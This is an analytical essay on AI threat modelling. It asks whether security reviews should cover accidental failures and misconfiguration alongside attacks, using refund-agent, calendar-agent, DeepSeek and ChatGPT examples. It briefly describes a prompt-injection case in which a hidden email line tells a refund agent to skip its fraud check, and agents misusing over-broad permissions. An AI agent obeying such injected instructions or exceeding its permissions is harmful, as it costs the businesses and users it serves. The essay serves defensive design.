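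Many entries in the analysis can't be sorted by intent. Under data trustworthiness, it covers both how an attacker might tamper with the data and what happens if the data drift or disappear. Under noisy inputs, it includes the possibility that an adversary adds the noise. This mixing is helpful for an all-cause scope, because the same weakness in the system allows both the attack and the accident.

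### Whether an unreliable system can be secure

McGraw and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument for including reliability: "No system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure." They treat security as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the whole system behaves and engineers can't add it as a separate part.

They don't set out their reasoning, but it could be that an attacker can usually do anything an ordinary user can do, and often more. If the hospital's chatbot reveals a patient's details in response to an ordinary request, an attacker can send that request too. When attackers can send every request that ordinary users can, the largest loss they can cause is at least as large as the largest loss from ordinary use.

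The reverse isn't true. The checksum caught random noise but did nothing against a forger, so reliability in ordinary use is at most a necessary condition for security.

Security doesn't always require reliability. A lock that jams shut half the time is unreliable, but it still keeps burglars out. A chatbot that keeps crashing may never leak anything. McGraw could fairly reply that availability is a security property too, so the owner of the jammed lock has suffered a security loss. But then the claim that security requires reliability depends partly on how one defines security. Attackers also can't trigger every failure. When a disk fails at random, nobody chose the moment, and perhaps nobody gains from it.

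The argument therefore works better as advice about where to look than as a strict rule. A team that cares only about attacks still has good reason to list ordinary failures, because an attacker may be able to reproduce many of them. It doesn't follow that every wrong prediction is a security failure. In slides from 2022, McGraw is more careful than the slogan, writing that security risks "sometimes" don't require an attacker and that insecure systems invite attacks.

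McGraw and colleagues also appeal to the history of software security. In the mid-1990s, people in the field found and fixed individual bugs but paid little attention to why there were so many. McGraw and colleagues call this "penetrate and patch" and see the same pattern in the publicity around attacks on machine learning. In an interview with Rik Farrow, McGraw objected to the idea that a new system is secure if known attacks fail against it. Fixing an overfitted model removes a weakness that future attacks might have used, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

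This is a good argument against relying on attack tests alone, but few careful defenders of testing propose that. McGraw told Farrow that NIST makes the mistake of relying on them alone, but the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy recommends testing mainly because it makes attacks harder to carry out.

### What changed with language models

In January 2024 the Berryville group adapted its 2020 list of 78 risks to large language models and ended up with 81. The top risk in 2020 was the adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model. Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* reports that the top risk in the new analysis was "recursive pollution", which can happen without an attacker. A language model makes mistakes, people post its text online, and developers collect that text to train the next model, which learns the mistakes. The 2020 list already included such loops,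 with the example of Google Translate learning from its own translations.

McGraw warned that the pollution could soon become impossible to control. Whether it does depends largely on how much of the new training data comes from models. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the statements people write are false, and that a model's error rate is always three percentage points higher than that of its training data. If half of each new training set comes from the previous model, the share of false statements in the data rises from 2% to 3.5% in the first round and levels off at 5%. If nine-tenths does, the share levels off at 29%.

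Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so training on generated text evidently hasn't ruined them. Developers may have filtered out the worst text or kept the share of generated text low. The risk is still a good example of why threat models should cover failures without an attacker as well as attacks, because an attacker could use the same route by posting false text on purpose. A record of where each piece of training text came from would help a developer with both problems.

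The other change concerned who can address the risks. The group linked 23 of the 81 risks (about 28%) to the "black box" of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) traces these risks to users knowing little about how providers collected and cleaned the training data. Developers themselves check the data only superficially because there is so much of it. A hospital that buys such a model can't inspect the data or retrain the model.

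An attack-only threat model has some of the same difficulty, since the hospital can't check the training data for poison either. In the interview with Farrow, McGraw proposes that regulators make developers disclose what they put into a model, like the ingredients on a can of food. Until regulators do, a hospital can question its supplier, test the model on its own scans and limit what it uses the model for. It is more likely to do these things if its threat model includes the risks.

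### Accidental misuse and rare failures at scale

Unlike the 2019 severity guide, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) tells developers that threat modelling "must also account for accidental misuse", meaning failures that cause harm without malicious intent.

The guidance describes three patterns of accidental misuse. Users may overestimate the system, as when a doctor treats a chatbot's answer as an expert opinion. They may use it for something its designers didn't intend, as when a nurse runs a child's scan through a model trained on adults and assumes it would refuse if that were unsafe. Or they may accept wrong answers because the design makes mistakes hard to see. Microsoft adds that models work less well in some languages and dialects, which makes failures harder to predict even when everyone means well.

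Microsoft also advises teams to identify the assets they want to protect before they consider attacks, and it counts users' safety and their trust in the system as assets. A team that starts with "doctors receive correct readings" will probably think of the worn scanner as well as the manipulated image.

The guidance then argues that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a system with users around the world. This is right for a large enough service, since three billion interactions a day would produce about 3,000 occurrences. But at the same rate, a hospital chatbot that answers 2,000 requests a day would average 0.73 occurrences a year, with about a 52% chance of at least one in a year. That chance is still too high to ignore if the result could be a fatal dose.

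Microsoft concludes that the traditional method of multiplying impact by likelihood "doesn't work for massively scaled systems". This seems too strong, because multiplying the harm of one failure by the number of failures expected in a year gives a product that grows with the number of users, as it should. The mistake is to use the likelihood of failure in a single interaction, one in a million, when the system handles billions of interactions. NIST's frequency scale avoids this mistake. On that scale, the global service's fault has a very high likelihood and the hospital's has a low one, though the model behaves identically in both.

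Microsoft instead proposes setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure might need only a plan for human review, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. This keeps a team from dismissing a severe failure because it is unlikely. Taken literally, though, it would put every severe failure anyone can imagine at the top of the list, so a team still needs a rough estimate of likelihood to decide how much to spend.

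The defences Microsoft recommends are probably better evidence for a wide scope than the arithmetic. They include giving a system access only to the tools it needs, requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and checking outputs before data leave the system. Microsoft designed these controls assuming that the model may misunderstand what people want. If the hospital's chatbot can't delete patient records without approval, the records are safer both when an email contains a hidden instruction and when the chatbot misreads a doctor's request.

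### Whether the list ever ends

An obvious objection is that a list of everything that could go wrong has no natural end. Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist, found other problems with such a list when he reviewed the Berryville analysis for *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He couldn't always tell which heading a problem belonged under. For instance, the list separates the confidentiality of data from its storage, although insecure storage is one way to lose confidentiality. Some risks, such as an attacker tampering with inputs, came up repeatedly, which made the list feel redundant.

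He also found that the entries were of different kinds. Some are actions an attacker could take, some are faults, and others, such as legal trouble, are consequences of other problems. A team working through such a list could easily count one problem three times, as the tampering, the weak storage that allowed it, and the lawsuit that followed.

Shostack called the analysis an important step and described its problems as "challenges, not fatal flaws". His criticisms were not objections to including accidents as such. He thought the analysis was more useful as a finished product than as a tool for producing new ones. He expected it to work best for people who already specialise in machine learning security, although they probably need it least. He also pointed out that its usefulness to engineers could be tested.

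McGraw and colleagues anticipated part of this. They admitted that the list was "somewhat dauntingly large" and meant engineers to use it as a reference when analysing a specific system. The slides in McGraw's *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) present the same 78 risks under the same ten headings. That format suits a reference work, but the overlap is still a problem for a team that wants to count or rank its risks.

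A team can limit an all-cause scope by starting from the losses it wants to prevent. A hospital might decide that it must prevent the exposure of patients' details, the corruption of scans and the loss of its systems during an emergency, and then list what could cause each one. It would leave out anything that leads to none of these losses, including some of the Berryville entries, such as the damage that a misbehaving model does to the reputation of the whole field. The hospital would need to list incorrect readings as a separate loss, since NIST's definition of a threat doesn't clearly cover them.

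Lists of attacks have no natural end either, because attackers keep inventing new ones. In NIST's guide, the sample list of adversarial events takes up five pages, while the non-adversarial list has 18 entries and fits on one, though those entries are broad and an AI system would need more of them. NIST also expects each organisation to decide what level of risk is too low to need further analysis, which gives assessors a stopping rule for both lists.

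### Skills and attention

Security staff may not know how to tell whether a model is overfitted or whether its test set is representative. The Microsoft guidance deals with this by making threat modelling a shared responsibility across engineering, product and design. McGraw told Farrow that when his group began reading papers on neural networks, it found that the researchers, in turn, knew nothing about security. If both groups have gaps, having them work together seems more promising than giving each its own list.

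A shared meeting doesn't help an organisation that has no machine learning engineers to invite. For a small clinic, a wider threat model may produce a list of statistical risks that nobody on the staff can assess. The clinic would at least know what to ask an outside expert, but it would have to pay that expert.

The objection about attention is harder to dismiss, because time spent on accidents can't be spent on attackers. McGraw and colleagues think attention was already skewed toward attacks. They accept that adversarial examples are a real danger, but complain that they get so much publicity that they "swamp out all other risks in most people's imagination". They give no figures for this, and a bias among researchers in 2020 is weak evidence of how a hospital's security team spends its time.

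Ranking attacks and accidents together could also push attacks down the list. Accidents leave records, so an assessor can often rate them confidently, whereas a serious attack may never have happened to the organisation. NIST allows assessors to treat an attack that nobody has observed as unlikely, or to assume the worst and treat it as certain to happen in the foreseeable future. The choice can decide the ranking. If the hospital rates the theft of its model as unlikely, the theft ties with the permission errors at moderate, but if it assumes the worst, the theft rises to very high. A team that adopts an all-cause scope should therefore choose one of these conventions before comparing scores, or it may neglect attackers just because its accident records are better.

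## The case for two disciplines with one shared analysis

An all-cause threat model ranks attacks and accidents together, although the evidence for each is very different. Joint analysis doesn't need that ranking, because security and reliability engineers analyze only the possible losses together, then look for causes with their own methods.

### Malice as one property of a fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) proposed a common vocabulary for reliability and security. It described the two fields as converging, as reliability researchers realised that studying only non-malicious faults left out part of the problem and security researchers realised that they had concentrated too much on confidentiality.

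In this vocabulary, a fault is the cause of an error, and an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service.

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds through a payment service. A customer returns a $40 kettle, and the agent misreads the price and requests a refund of $4,000. One component's failure can be an external fault for the next, as the agent's is here for the payment service. The payment service has no refund limit, which is a vulnerability. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm. The $4,000 refund waiting in the payment queue is an error. The payment service fails too if the money goes out, but not if a clerk notices the refund and deletes it first.

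An attack follows the same chain because it is a malicious external fault. If a customer uses an email to trick the agent into requesting the $4,000, the vulnerability, the error and the failure of the payment service are the same as before.

The taxonomy classifies faults by eight properties, each with two options. One is whether the fault is malicious. The others are when it arose, whether it is inside the system, whether nature or people caused it, whether it affects hardware or software, whether it was deliberate, whether incompetence was involved, and whether it is permanent. This gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense. A power surge, for example, has no intent. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations, of which six are malicious. They also distinguish malicious faults from deliberate ones, since an engineer who turns off a check to speed up refunds acts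 deliberately but not maliciously.

On one definition, a dependable system avoids failures "more frequent or more severe than is acceptable". This suits machine learning better than requiring every output to be accurate. A hospital can decide to accept two misread scans per thousand and treat any higher rate as a dependability failure, without having to settle whether each misreading violates integrity.

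The taxonomy also supports keeping two disciplines, because the right defence depends on which faults a team expects. Two identical servers protect against a broken disk, because disks mostly fail independently, but two identical refund agents would probably fall for the same email. Avižienis and colleagues recommend separately designed versions for design faults of this kind. Even then, a security specialist would ask whether an attacker could write an email that fools both versions.

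### From losses to causes

A taxonomy helps classify faults but doesn't find them. One method for finding them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains Leveson's insight that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. STPA-Sec extends the method to security.

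The analysis starts with losses and works down to causes. The table applies it to the refund agent.

| Step | Question | Answer for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | What must not happen? | The shop pays out money it doesn't owe |
| Hazard | What state of the system could lead to the loss? | A refund that the shop doesn't owe is waiting for payment |
| Control structure | Who gives commands to what, and what information comes back? | The agent commands the payment service and gets information from emails and order records |
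| Unsafe control action | Which command would create the hazard? | The agent issues a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Loss scenarios | Why might that happen? | Injected instructions, an over-broad permission, a missing refund limit or a badly set fraud threshold |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. A wrong refund in the queue does no harm if a clerk happens to notice it, but the analysis assumes that nobody will.

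An analyst looks for unsafe control actions by asking whether each command could cause harm if it is given, withheld, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continued for too long or stopped too soon. The refund agent might pay a refund that isn't due, withhold one that is, pay before the warehouse has opened the parcel, or keep repeating a payment because no confirmation arrived.

STPA-Sec differs from ordinary STPA only in the last step, where the analyst adds deliberate causes to accidental ones. The analyst can leave motive until then because a controller acts on its model of the system. If the agent's model wrongly shows that a laptop has been returned, the agent will refund it, whether the error came from a forged message or from a warehouse worker who scanned the wrong parcel.

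However, the method was not designed to combine security with reliability. Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition covering safety and security, but says that neither is equivalent to reliability. An agent that promptly pays every request, as its specification demands, may be very reliable and still bankrupt the shop. An agent that sometimes takes two tries to load a web page is slightly unreliable, but an analysis of losses would probably ignore this, so reliability engineers still have work to do outside the shared analysis.

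### Four causes of a wrong refund

Each of the four causes in the table could cost the shop about $4,000.

In an injection attack, a customer who has kept a $4,000 laptop hides a line in an email telling the agent to treat the laptop as returned and skip the fraud check. An agent with an over-broad permission to refund any order in the shop mixes up two order numbers and refunds a stranger's laptop instead of a returned kettle. An agent with no rule limiting refunds to the purchase price pays $4,000 for the $40 kettle.

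A model scores each claim from 0 to 1, and the shop holds back claims that score above 0.95. The team made a statistical mistake in choosing this fraud threshold, because its sample contained hardly any duplicate claims. An honest customer returns a laptop, forgets having already claimed the refund, and claims it again. The second claim scores 0.8, so it goes through.

The next table shows which controls would prevent the wrong payment in each case.

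| Control | Injected instructions | Over-broad permission | Missing refund limit | Badly set threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payment service checks each refund against the price, earlier refunds and the warehouse's record of returns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person checks the same records before any refund over $200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A filter looks for hidden instructions in emails | Often | No | No | No |
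| The agent can refund only the order under discussion | No | Yes | No | No |
| No single refund can exceed the price paid | No | No | Yes | No |
| The team resets the threshold using a representative sample | No | No | No | Yes |

The controls in the top two rows work against all four causes because they act on the refund itself, regardless of why the agent requested it. The other controls each remove one cause. A security team working alone might well buy the email filter, and a reliability team might reset the threshold, without either team proposing the check in the payment service.

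That check works only if the agent can't edit the records it uses, and keeping it working takes both disciplines. A reliability engineer would ask how often the records are wrong. If the warehouse handles 2,000 returns a day and fails to record 1% of them, the check will refuse 20 honest customers a day. A security engineer would ask what a thief will do next, such as mailing back a laptop box full of stones so that the warehouse records a return.

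The shop should still fix the individual causes. An agent that can access every order might reveal a customer's address, and a check on refunds would not prevent that.

The example also suits joint analysis because every wrong refund has to pass through one payment service, and the shop has records that show what it owes. A hospital has no equivalent record for a new X-ray, because it uses the model to find the correct reading. A radiologist can check the model's reading, but that costs much more than looking up a price.

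### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list and change events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and accidentally mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. This happens without an attacker, though an attacker might want the same email sent.

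Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects and what those people value. The user values privacy and colleagues value timely notice, so a leak of private information and a late message are both losses. They turn these losses into two rules that software can check. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee.

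Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by checking each tool call before it runs. It would block some flows of information, require others, allow safe ones automatically and ask the user about unclear cases. Doshi and colleagues prefer this to having another language model inspect the emails, because that model might not flag an appointment's title as sensitive.

A program tested the idea on a formal model, a simplified logical description of the system, by searching every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found ways for private data to leak when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules.

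This is good evidence that one set of limits can cover both accidents and attacks without making an agent useless. But Doshi and colleagues tested a small model, not a working product, and the guarantee depends on correct labels. If a calendar tool wrongly labels the appointment "public", the rule will let it through. They also didn't compare their analysis with separate safety and security reviews, so the test can't show that the joint starting point found more problems.

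### Why AI needs both, and where the goals conflict

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that organisations should explicitly name both safety and security as goals, because people who use one word for both may forget one of them. Their best example is medical devices. US manufacturers already had to manage device risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022.

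They see a similar imbalance in AI. In Meta's 2023 technical report on the language model Llama 2, they found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of which concerned the security of AI itself. Counting words is a crude test, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but the result suggests that a general commitment to safety won't necessarily lead a team to think about attackers.

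Qi and colleagues describe the two goals as different mathematical problems. Safety work usually looks for the model settings that minimise average harm over typical inputs. Security work looks for the settings that minimise the greatest harm an attacker's input can produce. A team that solves only one problem may discard a measure that would help with the other. For instance, the shop could ask customers, "Did you mean to claim this refund twice?" A thief would just click "yes", but the question might prevent most honest duplicates.

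They therefore recommend judging a measure separately against accidents and against attacks. For example, watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated text or images, help ordinary readers recognise such content, but someone who wants to deceive readers can often remove the marks.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer et al., 2020) opens with an example of the overlap between security and reliability, in which ordinary, well-intentioned use took down Google's internal password manager. In September 2012, Google emailed thousands of employees to announce a new Wi-Fi password for its commuter buses. So many of them looked it up at once that the main copy of the password manager stopped responding. The traffic moved to the backup, which failed in the same way, and recovery eventually required a power drill. The system had been built for a few administrators and had run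 for five years without an outage.

Reliability and security conflict most clearly when part of a system fails. Google gives the example of an access control list, which records who may use what. If the list doesn't load, a system designed purely for reliability "fails open" and lets everyone in so that work can continue, while one designed purely for security "fails closed" and lets nobody in. Google advises first deciding on the minimum security that the organisation will never give up, and then making the essential security services reliable enough to provide it.

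The refund agent faces this choice whenever the warehouse records are offline. If the payment service fails open, it pays every claim, which gives a thief a reason to knock the records offline. If it fails closed, honest customers wait for their money. The shop could compromise by automatically paying claims of up to $50, to a total of $2,000 a day, and sending the rest to a person. This would limit a day's losses from automatic payments to $2,000, whether an attack or a broken cable caused the outage. Google describes a similar limit called a change budget, which lets automated systems make changes up to a set amount before a human has to approve more.

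Some design choices improve both security and reliability. Google also recommends dividing systems into compartments to limit the damage from both attackers and accidental failures. If the refund agent has its own account with limited funds, neither a thief nor a software bug can use the agent to empty the payroll account.

### How well joint analysis performs

The most useful experiment would have some teams analyse an AI system jointly and others review its security and reliability separately, with the same total budget. Nobody seems to have published one, though the available studies test parts of the idea.

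The best controlled evidence concerns safety alone. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA and two older techniques to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The older techniques were fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component could fail. STPA covered more distinct software safety requirements than either, but it took longer for people with little or no experience. Some advocates of STPA have said that it takes less time than older methods, which may be true for experts but wasn't true here. The results may also differ for engineers who know their own system well.

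Comparisons that include security provide weaker evidence. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes Wei and Madnick's study of wireless software updates for cars. STPA-Sec found more hazards than another method, CHASSIS, though CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. Both methods cover safety and security together, so the study can't show that joint analysis beats separate analysis.

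The same paper criticises STPA-Sec for offering little guidance on security concepts and for supporting only security goals that relate to safety. An analyst who lists only injuries as losses could miss a theft of customer data. The refund example avoids this by counting lost money as a loss, but the analyst has to think to include it.

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) found another gap when it applied three methods to a ship's computer systems. STPA-Sec had no threat model to help analysts find new causes. STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack, systematically identified threats to each component, and the paper suggests using STRIDE's results as an input to STPA-Sec. This is fairly good support for keeping two disciplines, because the shared analysis identifies the dangerous commands, but people who know how attackers work still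 have to explain how someone could trigger them.

Research applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI systems has grown since 2025, but most of it shows that the method can be applied, not that it works better than separate reviews. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This is a weak comparison because a careful security team already uses some structure. The paper recommends STPA as a complement to existing methods or a check on their coverage.

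Language models may reduce the work this analysis takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of ways a control action could go wrong, with people reviewing the results. But the tool can introduce its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and identifies both possible accidents and possible attacks. The tool might email a report with unresolved errors, or someone might tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis.

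Google's reliability engineers have also adopted STPA. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) presents it as part of a shift from preventing failures of single components to managing complex interactions. Google says the method reveals risks in pure software that engineers weren't looking for. Google's use of it is some evidence that it is practical, although Google has more specialists than most organisations and can more easily spare the time.

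The evidence for starting from losses is stronger than the evidence for any savings. A small shop could get much of the benefit if one security engineer and one reliability engineer spent an afternoon on the refund agent's commands. A full analysis of a hospital's systems would take much more work, and there is no good estimate of how its cost compares with that of two separate reviews.

### Who owns a risk that both teams can see

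A shared analysis may leave each team assuming that the other will act. The security team might see the missing refund limit as a badly written requirement, while the reliability team sees it as an opening for thieves. Although both would be right, a year could pass without either team adding the limit.

Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues say in *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter of the Google book, that security and reliability are everyone's responsibility. They warn that if a company leaves this work to an isolated team that can't require others to make changes, the same failures will keep happening. The warning is sensible, but making everyone responsible doesn't settle who will add the refund limit.

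The chapter's more specific suggestions are better. Google places a "security champion" in product teams to work with its central security team. For complex products, the champion is a director or vice president who can weigh a launch against a security fix, find resources and settle disputes. The central team still reviews designs and sets standards. A senior engineering leader outside the product teams heads it, which makes it easier to raise problems that could delay a launch.

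Adkins and colleagues also give an example of dividing the work by control. A company has six products, each with 20 firewalls. A central team that configured all 120 would need to understand all six products. Instead, each product team can propose its own changes, and the security team can run the system that checks and applies them.

The shop could divide responsibility for the refund agent in the same way. The product team would own the refund limit, because it knows the prices and the returns policy. The security team would own the permissions and the email filter, and the reliability team would own the payment check and measure how often it refuses honest customers. One named manager would decide how much loss from wrong refunds the shop will accept, and would be accountable if losses exceeded that amount. The teams could then fix a wrong refund without first establishing whether it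 was an attack.

AI agents may make the boundary between the security and reliability teams less clear. Google's *AI in SRE* describes reliability engineers setting "Agentic Safety Guardrails" to limit what AI agents can do in live systems. Many companies would give a similar job to their security team, since restricting permissions is a traditional security task. Either arrangement can work if the company chooses one and tells both teams.

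Adkins and colleagues say Google's arrangement may not work well for a bank or a public utility, where other people may be accountable for security. It also won't suit a small shop, which has no vice presidents to appoint. The shop's owner could make the final decision, but would need advice from someone who wouldn't lose a bonus if the refund agent launched a month late.

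## Whether misconfiguration is a security matter

Security specialists were finding and ranking misconfigurations long before they had AI models to protect. They usually treat a dangerous setting as a security problem even if no one has exploited it. An AI threat model that leaves all settings to reliability engineers is therefore narrower than ordinary security practice.

Wrong settings do different kinds of harm. Suppose a hospital keeps its chatbot's conversations in a database. If the database has no password and a thief copies it, the missing password made the attack possible. If no thief has noticed yet, patients' details are still open to anyone who looks. If an engineer gives the database too little memory, replies slow down but the details stay private. An attack-only team would plan for the theft and could reasonably leave the memory shortage to reliability engineers. People disagree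 mostly about the second case, in which the database is open but no thief has found it.

### How software security classifies settings

OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation, ranks security misconfiguration second in the current edition of its list of the ten most critical web application risks, up from fifth in 2021. The category includes unchanged default passwords, open cloud storage and unnecessary services left exposed, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. About 3% of the applications tested had at least one of the category's 16 types of weakness.

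Those tests detect the weakness itself, so open storage counts even if no attacker ever finds it. But OWASP's ranking also considers how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness and how much damage would follow. Cryptographic failures affected 3.8% of applications, more than misconfiguration did, but ranked lower, in fourth place.

The CVE Program keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, define a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited, causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. A weakness only has to be exploitable, so it can qualify before any attack. The rules treat settings differently depending on who chose them and how well the vendor explained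 them.

| Setting | Is it a vulnerability under the CVE rules? |
| --- | --- |
| A vendor ships a database that anyone can open without a password, and doesn't document this | It should count |
| A vendor ships an insecure default that is consistently well documented and widely known | It need not count |
| A customer turns off the password, although the documentation clearly explains the effect | It should not count |
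| A setting has no effect on security | It should not count |

The open database in the third row is a security problem even though the customer's mistake has no catalogue number. A catalogue number alerts everyone who uses a product that they may need to act, but when one hospital turns off one password, only that hospital has anything to fix.

The CVE Program also forbids organisations from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, and it names artificial intelligence as an example. An insecure default in an AI product should therefore get the same treatment as one in any other product.

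### A setting that makes a model invent software

In September 2025, the US non-profit MITRE added *CWE-1434* to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), its catalogue of types of weakness. The entry covers generative models whose settings produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". The definition doesn't mention an attacker.

The entry's example is a coding assistant with its temperature set too high. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors the most likely next word. The model gives each candidate a score *s* and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If the assistant is choosing between the names of a real software package and an invented one, and the real name scores 4 points higher, it picks the invented name with probability 1/(1 + e^(4/*T*)). That is about two in a billion at a temperature of 0.2, 1.8%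 at 1, and 6.5% at 1.5.

If nobody has published a package under the invented name, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. If an attacker has published malicious code under that name, the programmer's computer may download and run it. MITRE notes that a model may invent the same name regularly, which helps an attacker guess which names to register. The setting is the same in both cases, and the programmer's company cannot control when somebody registers the name. A team that left the setting to reliability engineers until an attacker appeared would probably act too late.

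A low temperature doesn't remove the danger. If the invented package name scores 4 points higher than the real one, a temperature of 0.2 makes the assistant choose it almost every time. MITRE therefore also suggests an independent check that each package exists, is not obsolete and comes from a trusted party. This check would stop the harmless mistake as well as the attack.

The entry is better evidence of how specialists classify such settings than of how often those settings cause harm. When MITRE added it, the CVE catalogue contained no clear examples. That may be because people who report vulnerabilities describe the damage and don't always know which setting caused it. Under the entry, a bad setting counts as a vulnerability only when it could violate a security policy, for instance because someone uses the outputs in a security-critical decision, so a high temperature in a program that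 writes poems would not qualify.

MITRE's *CWE-1448*, published in April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses in AI products, 13 of which are also common in ordinary software. These 13 include missing permission checks and programs that run with more privileges than they need, which is a particular problem for AI agents. MITRE describes weaknesses by the insecure behaviour they produce, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. It adds that much recent AI research has concentrated on attacks, and that it is still difficult to separate common attacks from the weaknesses they exploit.

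### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the public internet with no password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database contained chat histories, secret keys and operational details. Visitors had full control over database operations, so they could presumably have altered or deleted records as well as read them.

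It is unclear how long the database was open. According to BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records*, it held more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January. That is about three weeks before Wiz announced the discovery, but the date of the oldest entry doesn't show when outsiders could first reach the database. It is also not publicly known whether anyone else found it first.

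Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that security researchers discover open data stores more often than anyone else. Nobody knows how often someone less honest has already copied the data, so a company would often be unable to classify an open database by whether an attack had occurred.

DeepSeek's database could also fall outside a threat model that covers only attacks specific to AI, because the same mistake could expose a shop's order records. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) counts a vulnerability as specific to AI only if it wouldn't exist without AI, and counts one that comes from the underlying software infrastructure as a software vulnerability. The study sensibly covers both. A team that used only the AI-specific part would miss the open database, even though it held people's conversations with an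 AI model.

### Settings as entry points

Defenders of an attack-only scope can reply that their threat models already include bad settings as entry points. For example, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, covers what attackers can do to AI systems, yet it includes misconfigurations in TensorFlow, a widely used framework for building models.

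Smith and Ingram describe configuration errors in the automated pipeline that tests and releases TensorFlow. An attacker could have used them to take over the machines that build the software, publish malicious releases and steal an access token. Companies that installed such a release could have been compromised without making any mistake. Smith and Ingram describe a possible attack rather than an actual one, so their attack-centred method includes weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited.

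This is a good reply for open databases and release pipelines. An attack-only team that looks carefully for entry points should find both, and it would recommend much the same fixes as an all-cause team. On this reading, the attack-only position is about as broad as the CVE definition, since both cover what someone could exploit. The position is too narrow only if the team hands misconfiguration to reliability engineers without first checking whether someone could exploit it.

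A list of entry points is less helpful when people receive data they never tried to get.

### The ChatGPT exposure of March 2023

In March 2023, some people saw other users' data while using ChatGPT normally. Sophos, a security company, blames a misconfiguration of Redis, a program that keeps data ready for quick access. Sophos also calls the event an attack.

OpenAI's own account supports neither description. The company mentions no attacker and traces the exposure to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected its server to Redis. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed the server in a way that inadvertently caused many more cancelled requests, which triggered the bug. Misconfiguration normally means a bad setting on sound software, and redis-py itself was faulty, though one could call the server change a deployment mistake.

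The server kept a pool of connections to Redis and reused them. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for responses. Suppose Ann asks for her account details and cancels after the request has gone out but before the server collects the response. The connection returns to the pool with Ann's details still in it. Ben's request then uses the same connection, and he receives Ann's details.

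Usually the leftover data was the wrong type for the new request, and the user just got an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the page displayed another person's information without an error.

A ChatGPT bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. During a nine-hour window, subscribers may also have seen someone else's name, email address, payment address, card expiry date and the last four digits of a card number. The bug may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that window. OpenAI believes that other people actually saw the data of extremely few subscribers, though it couldn't rule out cases before that window.

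Ann lost her confidentiality without an attacker, so a security loss doesn't require one. A team that covers only attacks could still argue that the bug was within its scope, because a thief could have kept reloading the subscription page in the hope of seeing other people's details. But Ben breaks no rule by opening his own page from his own account, so a team looking for a thief's methods might well miss the mix-up inside the server.

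Besides fixing the library, OpenAI added a check that the data returned by Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Like the payment service's check on refunds, this check can work whatever caused the mismatch.

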